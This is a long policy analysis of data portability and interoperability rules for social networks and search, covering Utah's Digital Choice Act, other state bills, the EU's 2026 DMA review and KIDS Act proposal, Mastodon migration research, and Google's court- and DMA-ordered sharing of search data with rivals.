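The app would find about 400 matches across Noor's entire history if it had 1,000 other customers, and 400,000, or 20 for each video she has watched, if it had a million. Real viewers overlap much more than this because so many of them watch the same popular videos, but those videos reveal the least about a person's taste. Portability therefore helps a newcomer learn faster from each customer, but the newcomer still needs a lot of customers.

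An outside company could know Noor's tastes very well and still be unable to rank her TikTok feed, because no data export would give it the new videos to rank.

Data exports should be most useful for things that many sellers offer, such as products, films and songs. Exported Google data slightly improved the picks of the AI shopping agents described earlier. However, imported histories made some of the simulated niche recommenders worse.

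### Utah adds the social graph

Governor Spencer Cox of Utah signed H.B. 418, the *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in March 2025 and said it "may be the most important thing we’ve done for a generation". Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had worked in the technology industry for ten years. The act took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to social media services of any size, except for some religious organisations, so a small forum could have the same duties as Facebook.

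The Act defines the social graph to include a user's connections, posts, comments, reactions and shares, other people's responses to that user's posts, and the metadata attached to all of these. The definition excludes private messages and anything else that other people have marked as private.

A company must give users, on request, a copy of this data that they can take to another service. It must also run a live interface that lets users share their data with other social networks and, if a user agrees, lets outsiders read that user's posts and learn of new ones.

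The interface has to use an open protocol, meaning a public technical standard without licence fees or patent restrictions. The Act doesn't specify one. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection may approve protocols, and courts will presume that a company using an approved one offers fair terms unless somebody shows otherwise. Bluesky's AT Protocol would be an obvious candidate. Project Liberty, a campaign group that backed the law, has developed its own protocol, so it has a stake in which ones the state approves.

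Utah's Digital Choice Act requires platforms to let users take their data out, but doesn't clearly require platforms to accept data from elsewhere. Someone who leaves Facebook can take their existing data, but their friends on Facebook may never see what they post next. Project Liberty's *Why Utah’s Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* overstates what the law does by comparing it to email, which works across different providers because they accept each other's messages.

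The Act offers an outside ranker a little more than the DMA does, because the ranker could obtain fresh posts, though only with each author's permission. The average Facebook user in the research that Keller cited had 328 friends. If one friend in ten authorised the ranker, it could build a feed from 33 people's posts. Requiring permission solves the problem of Keller's cousin and her private photos, since the cousin decides for herself, but feeds would have few posts until the service was already popular.

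The Act lets platforms withhold their inferences and "ranking systems", and doesn't mention clicks or viewing time. Users might argue that clicks and viewing time are personal data, but a company that wanted to withhold them could dispute this.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, asked Cox to veto the bill over privacy concerns. The Libertas Institute, a local libertarian group, opposed it for the same reason. A developer of small apps supported the bill, testifying that easier transfers would help him compete. DTI found only one participant in the debate who seemed to be an ordinary citizen.

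Platforms had substantial work to do to comply with the Act. After it passed, the Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard, observed that Google's and Facebook's existing transfer tools didn't include the social graph. Supporters expected companies to sue. It remains unclear whether any have, or what the large platforms have done to comply since July.

Utah's fines of up to $2,500 per violation may not deter companies. If the state counted a violation for each user whose request a company refused, refusing 10,000 users would cost up to $25 million. But the Act doesn't define a violation that way, and the division that enforces the Act must do so within its existing budget. By comparison, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for its handling of consent.

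### The Act changes before anyone has used it much

John Johnson, the only Utah senator who spoke against the bill in 2025, worried that it would make it harder for him to target voters online. In March 2026 he proposed a substitute bill that would have repealed the Act. The Utah Legislature instead amended the Act through its *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect on 1 July 2027.

| | Until July 2027 | From July 2027 |
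|---|---|---|
| Other people's responses to a user's posts | Part of the social graph, unless private | Not part of it |
| Other people's consent | A general rule that sharing needs the user's consent | Explicit consent before their data leaves in someone else's social graph |
| Choosing what to transfer | Not specified | Users can select part of their data |
| Speed | "Synchronous" sharing, with no deadline for copies | Real-time sharing, and copies within five business days |
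| Platforms' internal interfaces | Rival networks must get an equivalent version | No such duty |
| Accepting data from elsewhere | Not clearly required | Expressly not required |

The new deadlines favour users, and the new text also covers "other engagements" with posts, which might include some silent ones. But removing the duty on internal interfaces hurts competitors. A platform's own apps can often request data that outsiders can't. For example, Bluesky's Discover feed receives click data that other feeds don't. The original text would have given rival networks interfaces equivalent to the internal ones, although the exemption for ranking systems would have limited the data they could get.

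### Other American bills

South Dakota copied the idea with some useful changes. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 111* (2026) covers only services with more than 100 million monthly users, which spares small networks the expense. It lets users choose to have their data exported on a continuing basis, at least once every 24 hours. The governor signed the bill on 10 March 2026 (LegiScan, *SD SB111*, 2026), and it takes effect in July 2027.

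South Dakota's law also does not exempt inferences. It defines personal data as information linked to an identifiable person, which seems to include a platform's guess that someone likes cycling. If a court agreed, South Dakotans could take with them data that neither Utah's law nor Article 20 of the GDPR makes portable. The law would not require a platform to explain how its ranking works, however, and a label such as "likes cycling" is less useful than the clicks it was inferred from.

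Similar bills have done less well in other states. A New Hampshire committee voted 16–0 against one. Virginia's passed the state senate 40–0 but failed in March 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 85* (2026). It would have covered AI models as well as social media, letting users move their prompts, chat histories and what a model had inferred about them. This would have reduced the risk that an AI agent's memory locks users in.

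Stout (2026), in *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending*, objects that a conversation with ChatGPT loses its context when it moves to Claude or Gemini. He is right that the transcript won't reproduce the original model. But users would mainly want the new model to know their circumstances, and language models are good at reading text that another model wrote.

New York's bill, which was in committee in February 2026, resembles Utah's original law. It expressly covers other people's responses to a user's posts, which Utah has since removed from its law. The federal ACCESS Act, which Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2019, provided for portability and interoperability. It would also have let users appoint an outside agent, registered with the Federal Trade Commission, to manage their content and settings on a platform. That provision came much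 closer to middleware than any of the state laws. A House version passed the Judiciary Committee in 2021 without the provision on agents, and Congress enacted neither.

### Whose data is in the export?

Stout's strongest objection to the state bills is that one user's social graph contains other users' data. If Noor takes her posts to a new network, the comments under them go too, and the commenters may not want that network to have their names. The objection applies very well to Utah's original text and New York's bill.

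The GDPR has a general rule that portability must not harm other people's rights and freedoms. The 2017 guidelines apply it by limiting what the receiving company may do with the data. If Noor moves her address book to a new email provider, the provider may show it to her but may not send her contacts advertisements. This allows the transfer without asking everyone in the address book. But it relies on the new provider to follow the limits, and her contacts would have trouble finding out if it didn't.

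Utah will rely on consent instead. Stout thinks this makes interoperability practically impossible, because every social interaction involves more than one person. That seems too pessimistic, since from July 2027 Noor will be able to move her own posts and replies without the comments underneath. But her friend list is also data about her friends. If they have to opt in and most ignore the request, she will arrive on the new network with a short list, and the law will have done little to reduce network effects.

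Read literally, the consent rule also covers only people in Utah, because the Act defines a "user" as somebody located there. It wouldn't protect a friend in Nevada whose data is exported as part of a Utahn's social graph. Platforms will probably apply the same rule to everyone anyway, because they have little reason to build two systems.

A less cumbersome design would have the new network reveal a connection only after both friends had joined and agreed to be found. Nobody would have to answer requests from a service they had never heard of. But the two networks would need a way to match accounts without exchanging readable lists of names, and Utah's Act doesn't provide for one.

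NetChoice (2026), the trade association from the Supreme Court case, made a similar privacy objection when it asked South Dakota's governor for a veto, writing that exports would expose "the private data of every other person in their network". This overstates the risk, because the law lets platforms impose reasonable privacy terms on transfers.

NetChoice's First Amendment argument has a similar weakness. The group warned that the state would be forcing platforms to carry a competitor's content, but the law expressly says that no platform has to import anything. Its other arguments don't depend on imports. It called the handover of data and technology to rivals a taking of property without compensation, and argued that one state shouldn't set technical rules for a national service. It also warned that signing the bill would invite an "immediate legal challenge".

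### Checking who receives the data

Facebook's experience with Kogan's app shows why somebody should check who receives users' data, but if the platform does the checking, it is again policing its own competitors.

Under the GDPR, the company that sends the data isn't responsible for what the recipient later does with it, but the recipient has to obey the GDPR too. Gatekeepers such as Google and TikTok still review outside developers before letting them request users' data, and Meta has a portal for developers who want to connect.

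Utah's law offers less protection. It requires a recipient to safeguard the data according to its own privacy notice and security practices, so a company with weak standards only has to meet those. Stout is right to worry about this, especially when the recipient is abroad and state officials would struggle to enforce the law against it.

South Dakota lets platforms set reasonable terms for privacy and security, as long as they don't discriminate between services or unfairly favour their own. A platform could, for example, require every recipient to encrypt the data and pass the same security audit, and publish the standard so that rivals know what to expect. Security and openness therefore needn't conflict, although NetChoice sees an "irreconcilable tension" between them here. The expense is a better objection, since an audit that Google could easily afford could take a large share of a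 startup's budget.

DTI, which is backed by Google, Apple and Meta, has been working on this problem. Chris Riley, who drafted the plan for pluggable recommenders, went on to lead DTI. Its software already helps people move photos from Google to Apple and playlists between Apple Music and YouTube Music. It has also been developing a shared registry of vetted recipients, so that a small company could pass one check instead of a different one at every platform.

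Such a registry would lower costs for newcomers and make arbitrary refusals easier to spot. But its main backers are companies that must hand over data, so rivals may reasonably want a regulator to hear appeals. DTI's position on the laws is friendlier to users than this funding might suggest. It expects more states to pass portability laws and wants people to regard good portability as a right.

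## The EU's 2026 decision against mandatory social network interoperability

The EU's portability rules let people take their data out of a social network, but they don't let someone who leaves Facebook keep following the friends who stay. That takes horizontal interoperability, which Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act already requires of the largest messaging apps. The Act also required the European Commission to consider, by May 2026, whether social networks should have the same duty. In April 2026 the Commission decided that it was too early to extend the duty to them.

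The decision also affected third-party ranking. The Commission had asked about vertical interoperability too, and consumers were more interested in it than in horizontal interoperability.

### Messaging came first

When the Commission prepared the DMA in 2020, it considered interoperability for both messaging and social networks. According to Bruegel, it included social networks because of their strong network effects and because people largely stick to one personal network, such as Facebook. The final law requires interoperability only for messaging.

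Article 7 currently binds WhatsApp and Messenger, which both belong to Meta. When a rival service makes a reasonable request to connect, Meta has three months to get the basic functions working, and it can't charge for them. The requirement first covered text messages, pictures and other files sent between two people. It expanded to group chats two years after the Commission designated the service, and it will expand to voice and video calls after four years, which for WhatsApp means September 2027. Meta must keep messages as secure as before, including the encryption that stops anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading them. Users decide whether to accept messages from other services.

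So far this has changed little. CERRE's *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, found only two outside messaging services that had connected. The European Commission's *DMA Review* lists one early arrival, BirdyChat, among the law's benefits. Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, blames the law's design in *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) and wants the duty to cover all messaging services, not just those of gatekeepers. That would at least address one weakness of Article 7, which has no effect unless a rival asks to connect.

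Extending Article 7 to social networks would have bound Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, the four that the Commission has designated. It would not have covered X, which is also outside the portability rules. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that Meta would have had to let its users communicate with people on other networks.

### A post is harder to share than a message

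The Commission hired WIK, a German research institute, to find out whether social network interoperability was feasible and whether there was demand for it. The researchers reviewed the technical and academic literature, held a focus group with academics, and interviewed social network companies and civil society groups. They also surveyed consumers in all 27 EU countries and presented their preliminary conclusions at a workshop in Brussels. They finished the study in December 2025.

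They concluded that horizontal and vertical interoperability are technically feasible, though some parts would be difficult. But WIK's *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market* warns against copying the rules for messaging, because social networks vary much more than messaging services in what they do, how they work and how they make money.

Little work remains after a message is delivered to the recipients the sender chose, whereas a post can need further work for years. Suppose Noor moves to a small photo network that exchanges posts with Instagram.

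| What Noor does | What the two networks have to settle |
|---|---|
| Shares a photo with friends only | Who counts as a friend, if one network has mutual friends and the other has followers |
| Deletes the photo | How quickly Instagram must delete its copy |
| Blocks her former boss | Whether the block also works on Instagram |
| Posts a picture that breaks Instagram's rules but not her own network's | Whether Instagram may hide it, and whom she can complain to |

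None of this is impossible, and the servers of Mastodon, a network much like Twitter, deal with many of the same problems through an open protocol called ActivityPub. But Mastodon's servers mostly run the same software, while TikTok and LinkedIn were never designed to exchange anything.

### How a connection could help Instagram

WIK also warns that interoperability, though meant to weaken the gatekeepers' network effects, could entrench them further. Suppose, for example, that Noor has 100 friends. Seventy are only on Instagram, ten are only on the small network and twenty are on both. If the connection works badly, so that comments often fail to cross and search doesn't cover the other network, a friend on the other network might be worth half as much to her as one on her own.

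| | Value of Instagram, in friends | Value of the small network, in friends |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 90 | 30 |
| Poor connection | 90 + 10 × ½ = 95 | 30 + 70 × ½ = 65 |
| Perfect connection | 100 | 100 |

The small network gains much more than Instagram in both cases, so the usual argument for interoperability holds up. But Instagram gains too, because a perfect connection lets Noor follow her ten friends from Instagram, so they are no longer a reason to install the small network's app as well. A newcomer that would have grown as people's second network now has to persuade them to leave Instagram altogether.

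If the connection is poor, the newcomer may lose users like Noor. She has less reason to use both apps, and if she has to choose one, Instagram is still clearly better. Whether this loss would outweigh what the newcomer gains from the connection depends on how many people already use several networks. The risk seems smaller with a network like Facebook, whose users have mostly stayed on one network.

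Horizontal interoperability would let people who disliked Instagram's ranking move to a network that ranked better without losing their friends. But each network would keep both its data and its ranking, so even a perfect connection would leave the data loop intact. Instagram would still train its ranking on data from all its users, while the newcomer would have data only from its own.

### What "no clear demand" left out

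The Commission's press release of 28 April 2026, *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose*, summarised the study as finding "no clear demand for interoperability between designated social networks". MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026) reported the finding similarly.

The European Commission's staff paper, published alongside the review, is less negative. It describes both the interview and survey results as mixed. Consumers were more interested in vertical interoperability than in horizontal, but the companies and groups interviewed were less sure what either would be used for. Sheikh (2026), in *How the EU Kids Act Can Promote Interoperability for Online Safety*, adds that survey respondents were interested in outside tools for privacy, security and content moderation.

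The press release is true but covers only half of the study, the half on horizontal interoperability, meaning connections between networks. It omits the finding that consumers preferred vertical interoperability. Read literally, the line also covers only connections among giants such as Facebook and TikTok, and not those between a giant and a newcomer, which matter more for competition.

This preference is also limited evidence of demand for middleware. The staff paper's examples of vertical interoperability are content moderation and polls, not ranking. Someone who would like a better spam filter on Facebook doesn't necessarily want another company to choose their posts. It is also easy to express interest in a tool that doesn't exist yet. On Bluesky, where outside feeds are free and take one tap to open, most people still read other feeds instead.

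The Commission's other reason was that it was too early to judge Article 7. This is a reasonable argument against extending the article to more services, since calls between messaging apps aren't compulsory until 2027 and two small services can't show what happens when a large rival connects. But it is a weak argument against vertical interoperability, because even a complete record of how WhatsApp exchanges messages would reveal very little about whether people want someone else to rank their feed.

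The question in the law concerned only Article 7, so interest in vertical interoperability was not obviously relevant to the decision. The Commission also decided against revising any other part of the DMA. It promised to keep monitoring demand for both kinds of interoperability and plans its next review for 2029.

### Critics, and reasons for caution

EFF, the American digital rights group, was among those who objected. Writing for EFF, Gullo (2026) argued in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* that demand won't appear on a large scale until people see real progress towards interoperability. This argument has some merit, because nobody can currently follow an Instagram friend from a rival app, so a survey has to ask people to imagine it. But the same argument would justify making companies build almost anything, since anyone can claim that demand will come later. A duty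 limited to public posts would be a cheaper way to test demand, and it would avoid the hardest privacy problems.

Gullo also accused the Commission of using technical complexity as an excuse, and pointed out that the DMA already requires interoperability for encrypted messaging, which is also difficult. She is right about messaging, but the Commission accepts in its staff paper that connecting social networks is feasible, and it gave demand and timing as its reasons for not requiring it. Her complaint about delay is stronger, because the largest networks can grow for another three years without a duty to interoperate.

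CERRE argues for caution. Its report had support or input from Amazon, Apple and Google, but also from Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and the telecoms or competition regulators of France, Greece and the Netherlands. Meta, which has the most to lose, isn't on the list, and the authors alone are responsible for the report's contents. These are reasons not to dismiss it as the work of companies protecting themselves.

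Even Euroconsumers, which wants stronger rules for messaging, told the Commission that extending interoperability to social networks "may not be advisable" because of the technical, security and privacy problems.

Facebook's old API had the same privacy problem. If Noor can see her friends' Instagram posts on a small network, a dishonest company could set up such a network just to collect those posts. If Meta vetted the networks that connect, it would again be policing its own competitors. Email has had the same weakness for decades, but the sender at least knows which address an email is going to.

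### Why people change Mastodon servers

Mastodon, which has about 740,000 active users on more than 8,000 independent servers, offers some evidence about what happens when social networks are connected. People on different servers can follow each other, and someone who moves to a new server keeps their followers.

Philipp Riederle, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected millions of posts from thousands of these servers, identified people who had moved, and analysed what they wrote about their reasons and experiences. In *Does Digital Platform Interoperability Deliver on Its Expectations?* (2026), he used the posts to examine three common expectations: that interoperability cancels out the advantage of large networks, that it makes switching easy, and that a shared standard makes all services alike. The first two were only partly true, and the third looked wrong.

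A summary for a wider audience by Riederle (2026), in *How social media interoperability could restore user choice*, draws a lesson from each.

Telephones and email connect people who already know whom they want to reach. People also use social networks to search, join public conversations and come across posts by strangers. Mastodon works well for contacting a known person but badly for these other uses, because a small server doesn't receive everything that people post elsewhere. People on small servers felt that they were missing out, and some moved to larger ones. Riederle attributes the problem to Mastodon's tiny paid team and its reliance on volunteers, not to any technical barrier.

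An earlier study, *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), tracked people who had joined from Twitter and found that 4.09% later changed servers. They commonly moved in the other direction, from large general servers to specialised ones, such as those for historians or AI researchers. On average, 47% of the people they had followed on Twitter who also moved to Mastodon joined the same new server at some point, most of them before they did. They didn't need to share a server to stay in touch, but they may have wanted the company or had the same interests as their friends. Either way, the choice of server still matters even when all the servers are connected.

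Riederle distinguishes user assets, which a person has built up, from provider services, which a server supplies. User assets should move with the user, who should be able to choose provider services separately.

| | Examples | On Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| User assets | Followers | Move to the new server |
| User assets | Handle, old posts, membership of a community | Stay behind |
| Provider services | Moderation rules, legal jurisdiction, quality of service | Come as a fixed package |

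Someone who likes a server's moderation but finds the server slow has to accept both or leave and lose their old posts. Finding a server with a better combination of services also takes research. Riederle recommends making all user assets portable and letting people choose each service separately, and cites Bluesky as proof that this can work.

Under this distinction, a person's contacts and history are assets and ranking is a service, so Riederle's advice points towards separating the two. But his evidence doesn't test this directly, because Mastodon's main feed shows posts in chronological order and people had little reason to change servers for better ranking.

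Servers that share a common standard still differ in quality and in how they are run, moderated and governed. People left badly run servers, which suggests that losing users can discipline a provider even when switching isn't easy.

These findings come from people who moved and wrote about it. People who wanted to leave but gave up are harder to find in such data, and the study can't measure how common each reason is. Mastodon's operators also want their servers to be connected, while Meta would have good commercial reasons to make posts from other networks load slowly or appear near the bottom of the feed. A legal duty to interoperate would therefore need closer supervision than Mastodon has needed.

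### Panoptykon's three steps

The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon had asked the Commission to go well beyond Article 7 and open the largest platforms to outside ranking. In an essay written before the decision, Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, describes a plan that would use three laws:

1. **The Digital Markets Act.** The EU would extend Article 7 to social networks and let users replace core functions of a dominant platform, including its ranking algorithm, with an independent service. Competitors would get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
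2. **The Digital Fairness Act.** This is a planned consumer law against manipulative design. It would let people use any app they liked to read a platform. It would also give them a right to "fair optimisation", meaning a real choice in how a recommender works and what it works towards.
3. **The Digital Services Act (DSA).** The Commission would first enforce the existing rules on recommenders, then interpret them broadly to encourage platforms to offer outside ones. A revision planned for 2027 could make the rules stronger.

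The first step is the closest of the three to full middleware, and the Commission's decision has delayed it until at least the next review, unless the Commission extends an existing duty to cover it. Article 6(7) of the DMA already requires gatekeepers to give outsiders free access to features of their operating systems, such as Apple's iOS. After a market investigation, the Commission can extend a duty like this to other kinds of service without proposing a new law. Platforms would probably challenge such an extension in court, since letting a rival rank a feed is quite different from opening a phone's Bluetooth functions to a rival's headphones.

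The second step is more modest but might change more in practice. It would protect outside apps from being cut off as Tweetbot was, and it would work on phones, where browser extensions mostly don't. Like an extension, though, an outside app could rank only the posts the platform sent it. Szymielewicz considers this kind of interoperability relatively easy to implement. That seems right for reading posts but much less certain for advertising, since the platform would want its ads to appear in every app.

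The third step involves the DSA, which requires very large platforms to reduce "systemic risks", for example to public debate and mental health. The Commission can issue guidance on how to do so, and Szymielewicz wants it to recommend outside curation. She hopes for algorithms that promote social dialogue and good journalism.

People who distrust regulators fear that this would let officials steer feeds. If a platform could reduce its legal risk by offering approved rankers, EU officials would have to approve them, and would face constant pressure to favour some kinds of political content over others. Even readers who trust the present Commission have reason to worry, because its successors would inherit the power. The obvious safeguard is to certify rankers only for security and privacy, and let users judge the recommendations. Officials would then have no say over which posts rank highly,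 but they also couldn't guarantee the healthier debate that Panoptykon wants.

### What EU law requires of ranking now

Existing EU law gives users some control over ranking, but only within the options a platform provides. Two articles of the DSA matter most.

Article 27 applies to online platforms except those run by small companies. A platform has to explain in its terms and conditions which factors matter most in its recommendations, and why. It doesn't have to offer more than one way to rank content, but if it does, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the ranked content appears.

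Article 38 adds a requirement for the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each of their recommenders must have at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which here means using personal data to predict things like a user's interests or behaviour. The platform can still rank posts in this option, for example by date or by popularity in the user's country, but it must do so with much less information about the user.

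Szymielewicz complains that most large platforms offer such a feed but hide it or make the choice temporary, so users have to keep selecting it. Better enforcement would fix this. But neither article mentions outside rankers, as she acknowledges, and a court might well reject an interpretation that added them.

Australia's 2026 opt-out bill has the same limit. It would let users turn off a platform's ranking but not replace it with another company's.

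| | Can users turn off personalised ranking? | Can they bring in an outside ranker? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Only if the platform offers it | No |
| DSA, Article 38 | Yes, on the largest services | No |
| Australia's bill | Yes | No |
| Panoptykon's plan | Yes | Yes |

An off switch for ranking costs little to implement and raises few privacy problems, because no data leave the platform. But it puts little pressure on the platform to rank better. Suppose the accounts that Noor follows publish 600 posts a day and she reads 94, like the median participant in the X experiment. If she turns ranking off and reads the newest posts, she misses the other 506, or 84%, however good they are. The platform's ranking only has to be better than this feed of the newest posts. An outside ranker would be a much tougher competitor, since it could also pick the best 94 of the 600.

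Some people will still prefer a chronological feed, because they find it calmer or don't want a company to profile them. The off switch gives them what they want, so they don't need a market in rankers.

### Outside tools for parents

Five months after calling interoperability for social networks premature, the European Commission proposed a limited form of it for children in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026. The proposal would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms.

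The proposal has more than 40 articles, though the age limit got most of the attention. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that parents could open restricted accounts for children aged 13 and 14. These accounts would have permanent parental controls and a limit of one hour a day, which parents could shorten but not extend. Parents would also approve new contacts. The proposal regulates how services work, including their recommenders, and mostly does not regulate content.

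Sheikh points to the section on tools for guardians, which would let parents manage screen time and account settings and receive warnings about risks. On very large platforms, parents could also use interoperable tools from other companies to supplement the platform's own safety measures.

This is vertical interoperability, and it would cover X and YouTube, which an extension of Article 7 would have missed. Sheikh thinks it may follow up on the interest in outside privacy and moderation tools that the WIK survey found, though the proposal doesn't mention this. He hopes it will let families choose their own filters and even algorithmic feeds. Filters seem likely enough, but feeds seem less likely because a ranker needs access to a platform's stock of posts, which a tool that sets bedtimes and blocks strangers can do without.

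If feeds did qualify, there might be enough customers. Suppose the EU has about nine million children aged 13 and 14, and only they have accounts that such tools can manage. The imaginary ranking company from earlier needed 176,000 subscribers at $3 a month, or about one in 50 of these children. Worried parents may also be more willing to pay for their children's feeds than adults are for their own. But the company would have to support many languages and would probably need stricter security, so its costs would be higher than in the earlier example.

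Privacy would be harder to get right than revenue. A guardian tool may see a teenager's contacts, searches and viewing history without the teenager's consent. It may also see posts and comments by the teenager's friends, whose parents chose a different tool or none. Running outside software on the platform's servers would limit how much data leaves them, but parents would still see whatever the tool reported. That is the main danger for some teenagers, such as gay teenagers with hostile parents.

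The proposal was still a draft in early December. In *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, Marsh (2026) doesn't oppose limits on children's access but criticises the proposal as rushed and finds significant shortcomings in both its text and the Commission's analysis of its effects.

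## Making Google share its search data with rivals

In July 2026, three months after deciding not to make social networks connect to each other, the European Commission ordered Google to share records of what people search for and click on. A US federal court had ordered something similar in 2025. A search engine is a kind of recommender that ranks web pages for a query instead of posts for a feed, and Google benefits from the same data loop as a social network. Both orders are meant to weaken this loop by giving rivals pooled data from many Google users, without requiring those users to move any data themselves.

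### What Google learns from a click

In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design its order, uses one of his own searches to show what Google can learn from its users. He typed "grand prix", left the results page without clicking, and tried "grand prix attack", which is a chess opening. He then spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 38 seconds on a Reddit thread before moving to a video and not coming back. Google can learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess, that the Reddit thread was more useful than the chess.com page, and that a video may be the best answer.

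Other search engines could use such records to decide which pages to collect for their index (the list of pages they can return), interpret vague queries, and rank results.

Extra clicks help less and less, though. Suppose page A satisfies 60% of its visitors and page B satisfies 50%. A search engine that has seen n visits to each page can estimate the gap between them with a typical error of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n) = 0.7 ÷ √n

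Halving the error takes four times as many visits. The table compares Google with a rival that has a tenth as much data. The true gap is 10 percentage points.

| Query | Google's visits per page | Google's typical error | Rival's visits per page | Rival's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1,000,000 | 0.07 points | 100,000 | 0.2 points |
| Fairly rare | 1,000 | 2 points | 100 | 7 points |
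| Very rare | 50 | 10 points | 5 | 31 points |

For the common query, both companies can see that page A is better, so Google's extra 900,000 visits add almost nothing. For the fairly rare query, only Google has enough data to be confident about which page is better. For the very rare query, even Google has little data, although it can also learn from similar queries.

The American court found that people enter nine times more queries on Google than on all its rivals combined, and 19 times more on mobile devices, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (2026). Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of queries and clicks. Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much, according to the ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google's use of only 13 months of data suggests that older clicks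 add little to its ranking, perhaps only because they are out of date.

Rare queries also make up a large part of what people search for. Each day, 15% of the queries Google receives are ones it has never seen before. Desfontaines argues that users will often find a search engine unacceptable if it answers 90% of queries well and fails on the rest. Google's data could greatly improve a rival's answers to rare queries such as "grand prix attack", but would hardly improve its answers to common ones such as "capital of Switzerland".

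### The American remedy

In 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive agreements that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta chose the remedies on 2 September 2025. Three months later, the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explained the terms of the final judgment.

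Google has to provide three things to competitors that qualify:

- **Index data.** These are information about the pages in Google's search index, which could help a rival find pages it has missed.
- **Interaction data.** Mehta saw a good case for sharing the data behind Glue, a Google system that learns from what people do on the results page.
- **Search results and text advertisements.** A rival can show Google's while it builds its own.

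The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, points out in *Anonymizing Search* (2026) that the definition of user data in the case explicitly includes rare queries.

To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. An AI company can qualify if one of its product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble qualifying.

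Google wanted competitors to requalify every year, and Mehta agreed. The government and the states had called this red tape and preferred audits, but he reasoned that an audit might come only after someone had misused the data. Google also wanted the court to judge who qualifies. Mehta instead gave that decision to the Department of Justice and the states, so Google does not vet its own competitors. The department and the states consult a Technical Committee created to help them enforce the judgment.

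The committee also helps shape the licences. KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) recommends that Google deliver user data often, include plenty of detail about each query and charge only the marginal cost of supplying it. A low price would matter most to small companies, and frequent delivery would matter most to any company whose users search for news.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, to require screens where users choose a search engine, or to ban Google from paying for default placement. He also did not require Google to share advertising data, because the government had not shown how that would increase competition. Default agreements must now end after a year, but Google can bid for them again. That could limit the effect of data sharing, because a rival with better rankings still has to persuade people to change the default on their phones.

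Both sides have appealed. Google is asking the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Success would probably also end its duty to share data. The enforcers want a tougher remedy and object to Google's continued sharing of advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Google and the Department of Justice jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

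Google and the enforcers are also still arguing over how to carry out the judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond the court's order.

### The data Google first offered in Europe

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give other search engines its "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must anonymise any personal data. The EU could impose this duty on Google without proving that the company had broken the law.

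Google opened a licensing programme on 6 March 2024, a day before the duty applied. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that the dataset had around 30 billion rows per quarter, but gave users' locations only by country and didn't show how long they stayed on a page. Google released it once a quarter, and the data were four and a half months old on average. Google also excluded AI chatbots from the programme.

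Hardly any company wanted the data. Desfontaines, who questioned Google's competitors for the Commission, writes that they didn't think the offer was worth taking. The biggest problem was how Google had anonymised the data. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed that exact text in the previous 13 months. It then gave figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country and on the same type of device. In March 2026 eighteen European industry groups urged the Commission's president to act on Google's compliance in search, according to PPC Land.

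### How a threshold removes the useful rows

A small invented example shows what such a rule does. Suppose 1,000 people make one search each. Four popular queries attract 145 people apiece, which accounts for 580 searches. The other 420 people all type something that nobody else does. With a threshold of 30, only the four popular queries remain:

Distinct queries removed: 420 ÷ 424 = 99%

Searches removed: 420 ÷ 1,000 = 42%

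The threshold protects everyone who typed an unusual query, but a rival that buys the data learns about four queries that it could probably answer already.

The example's numbers match an estimate for Google's real dataset. A counterproposal published in April 2026 and cited by PPC Land estimated that Google had left out more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of total query volume. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says the method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

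A better rule checks how rare each word is, rather than the whole query. Most rare queries combine ordinary words in unusual ways, while a password or a parcel number is rare in itself. The figures below are also invented.

| Query | People who typed exactly this | People who used its rarest word | Needs 30 people for the whole query | Needs 50 people for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weather tomorrow | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | Kept | Kept |
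| grand prix attack for beginners | 14 | 90,000 | Removed | Kept |
| moss killer safe for hedgehogs | 3 | 6,000 | Removed | Kept |
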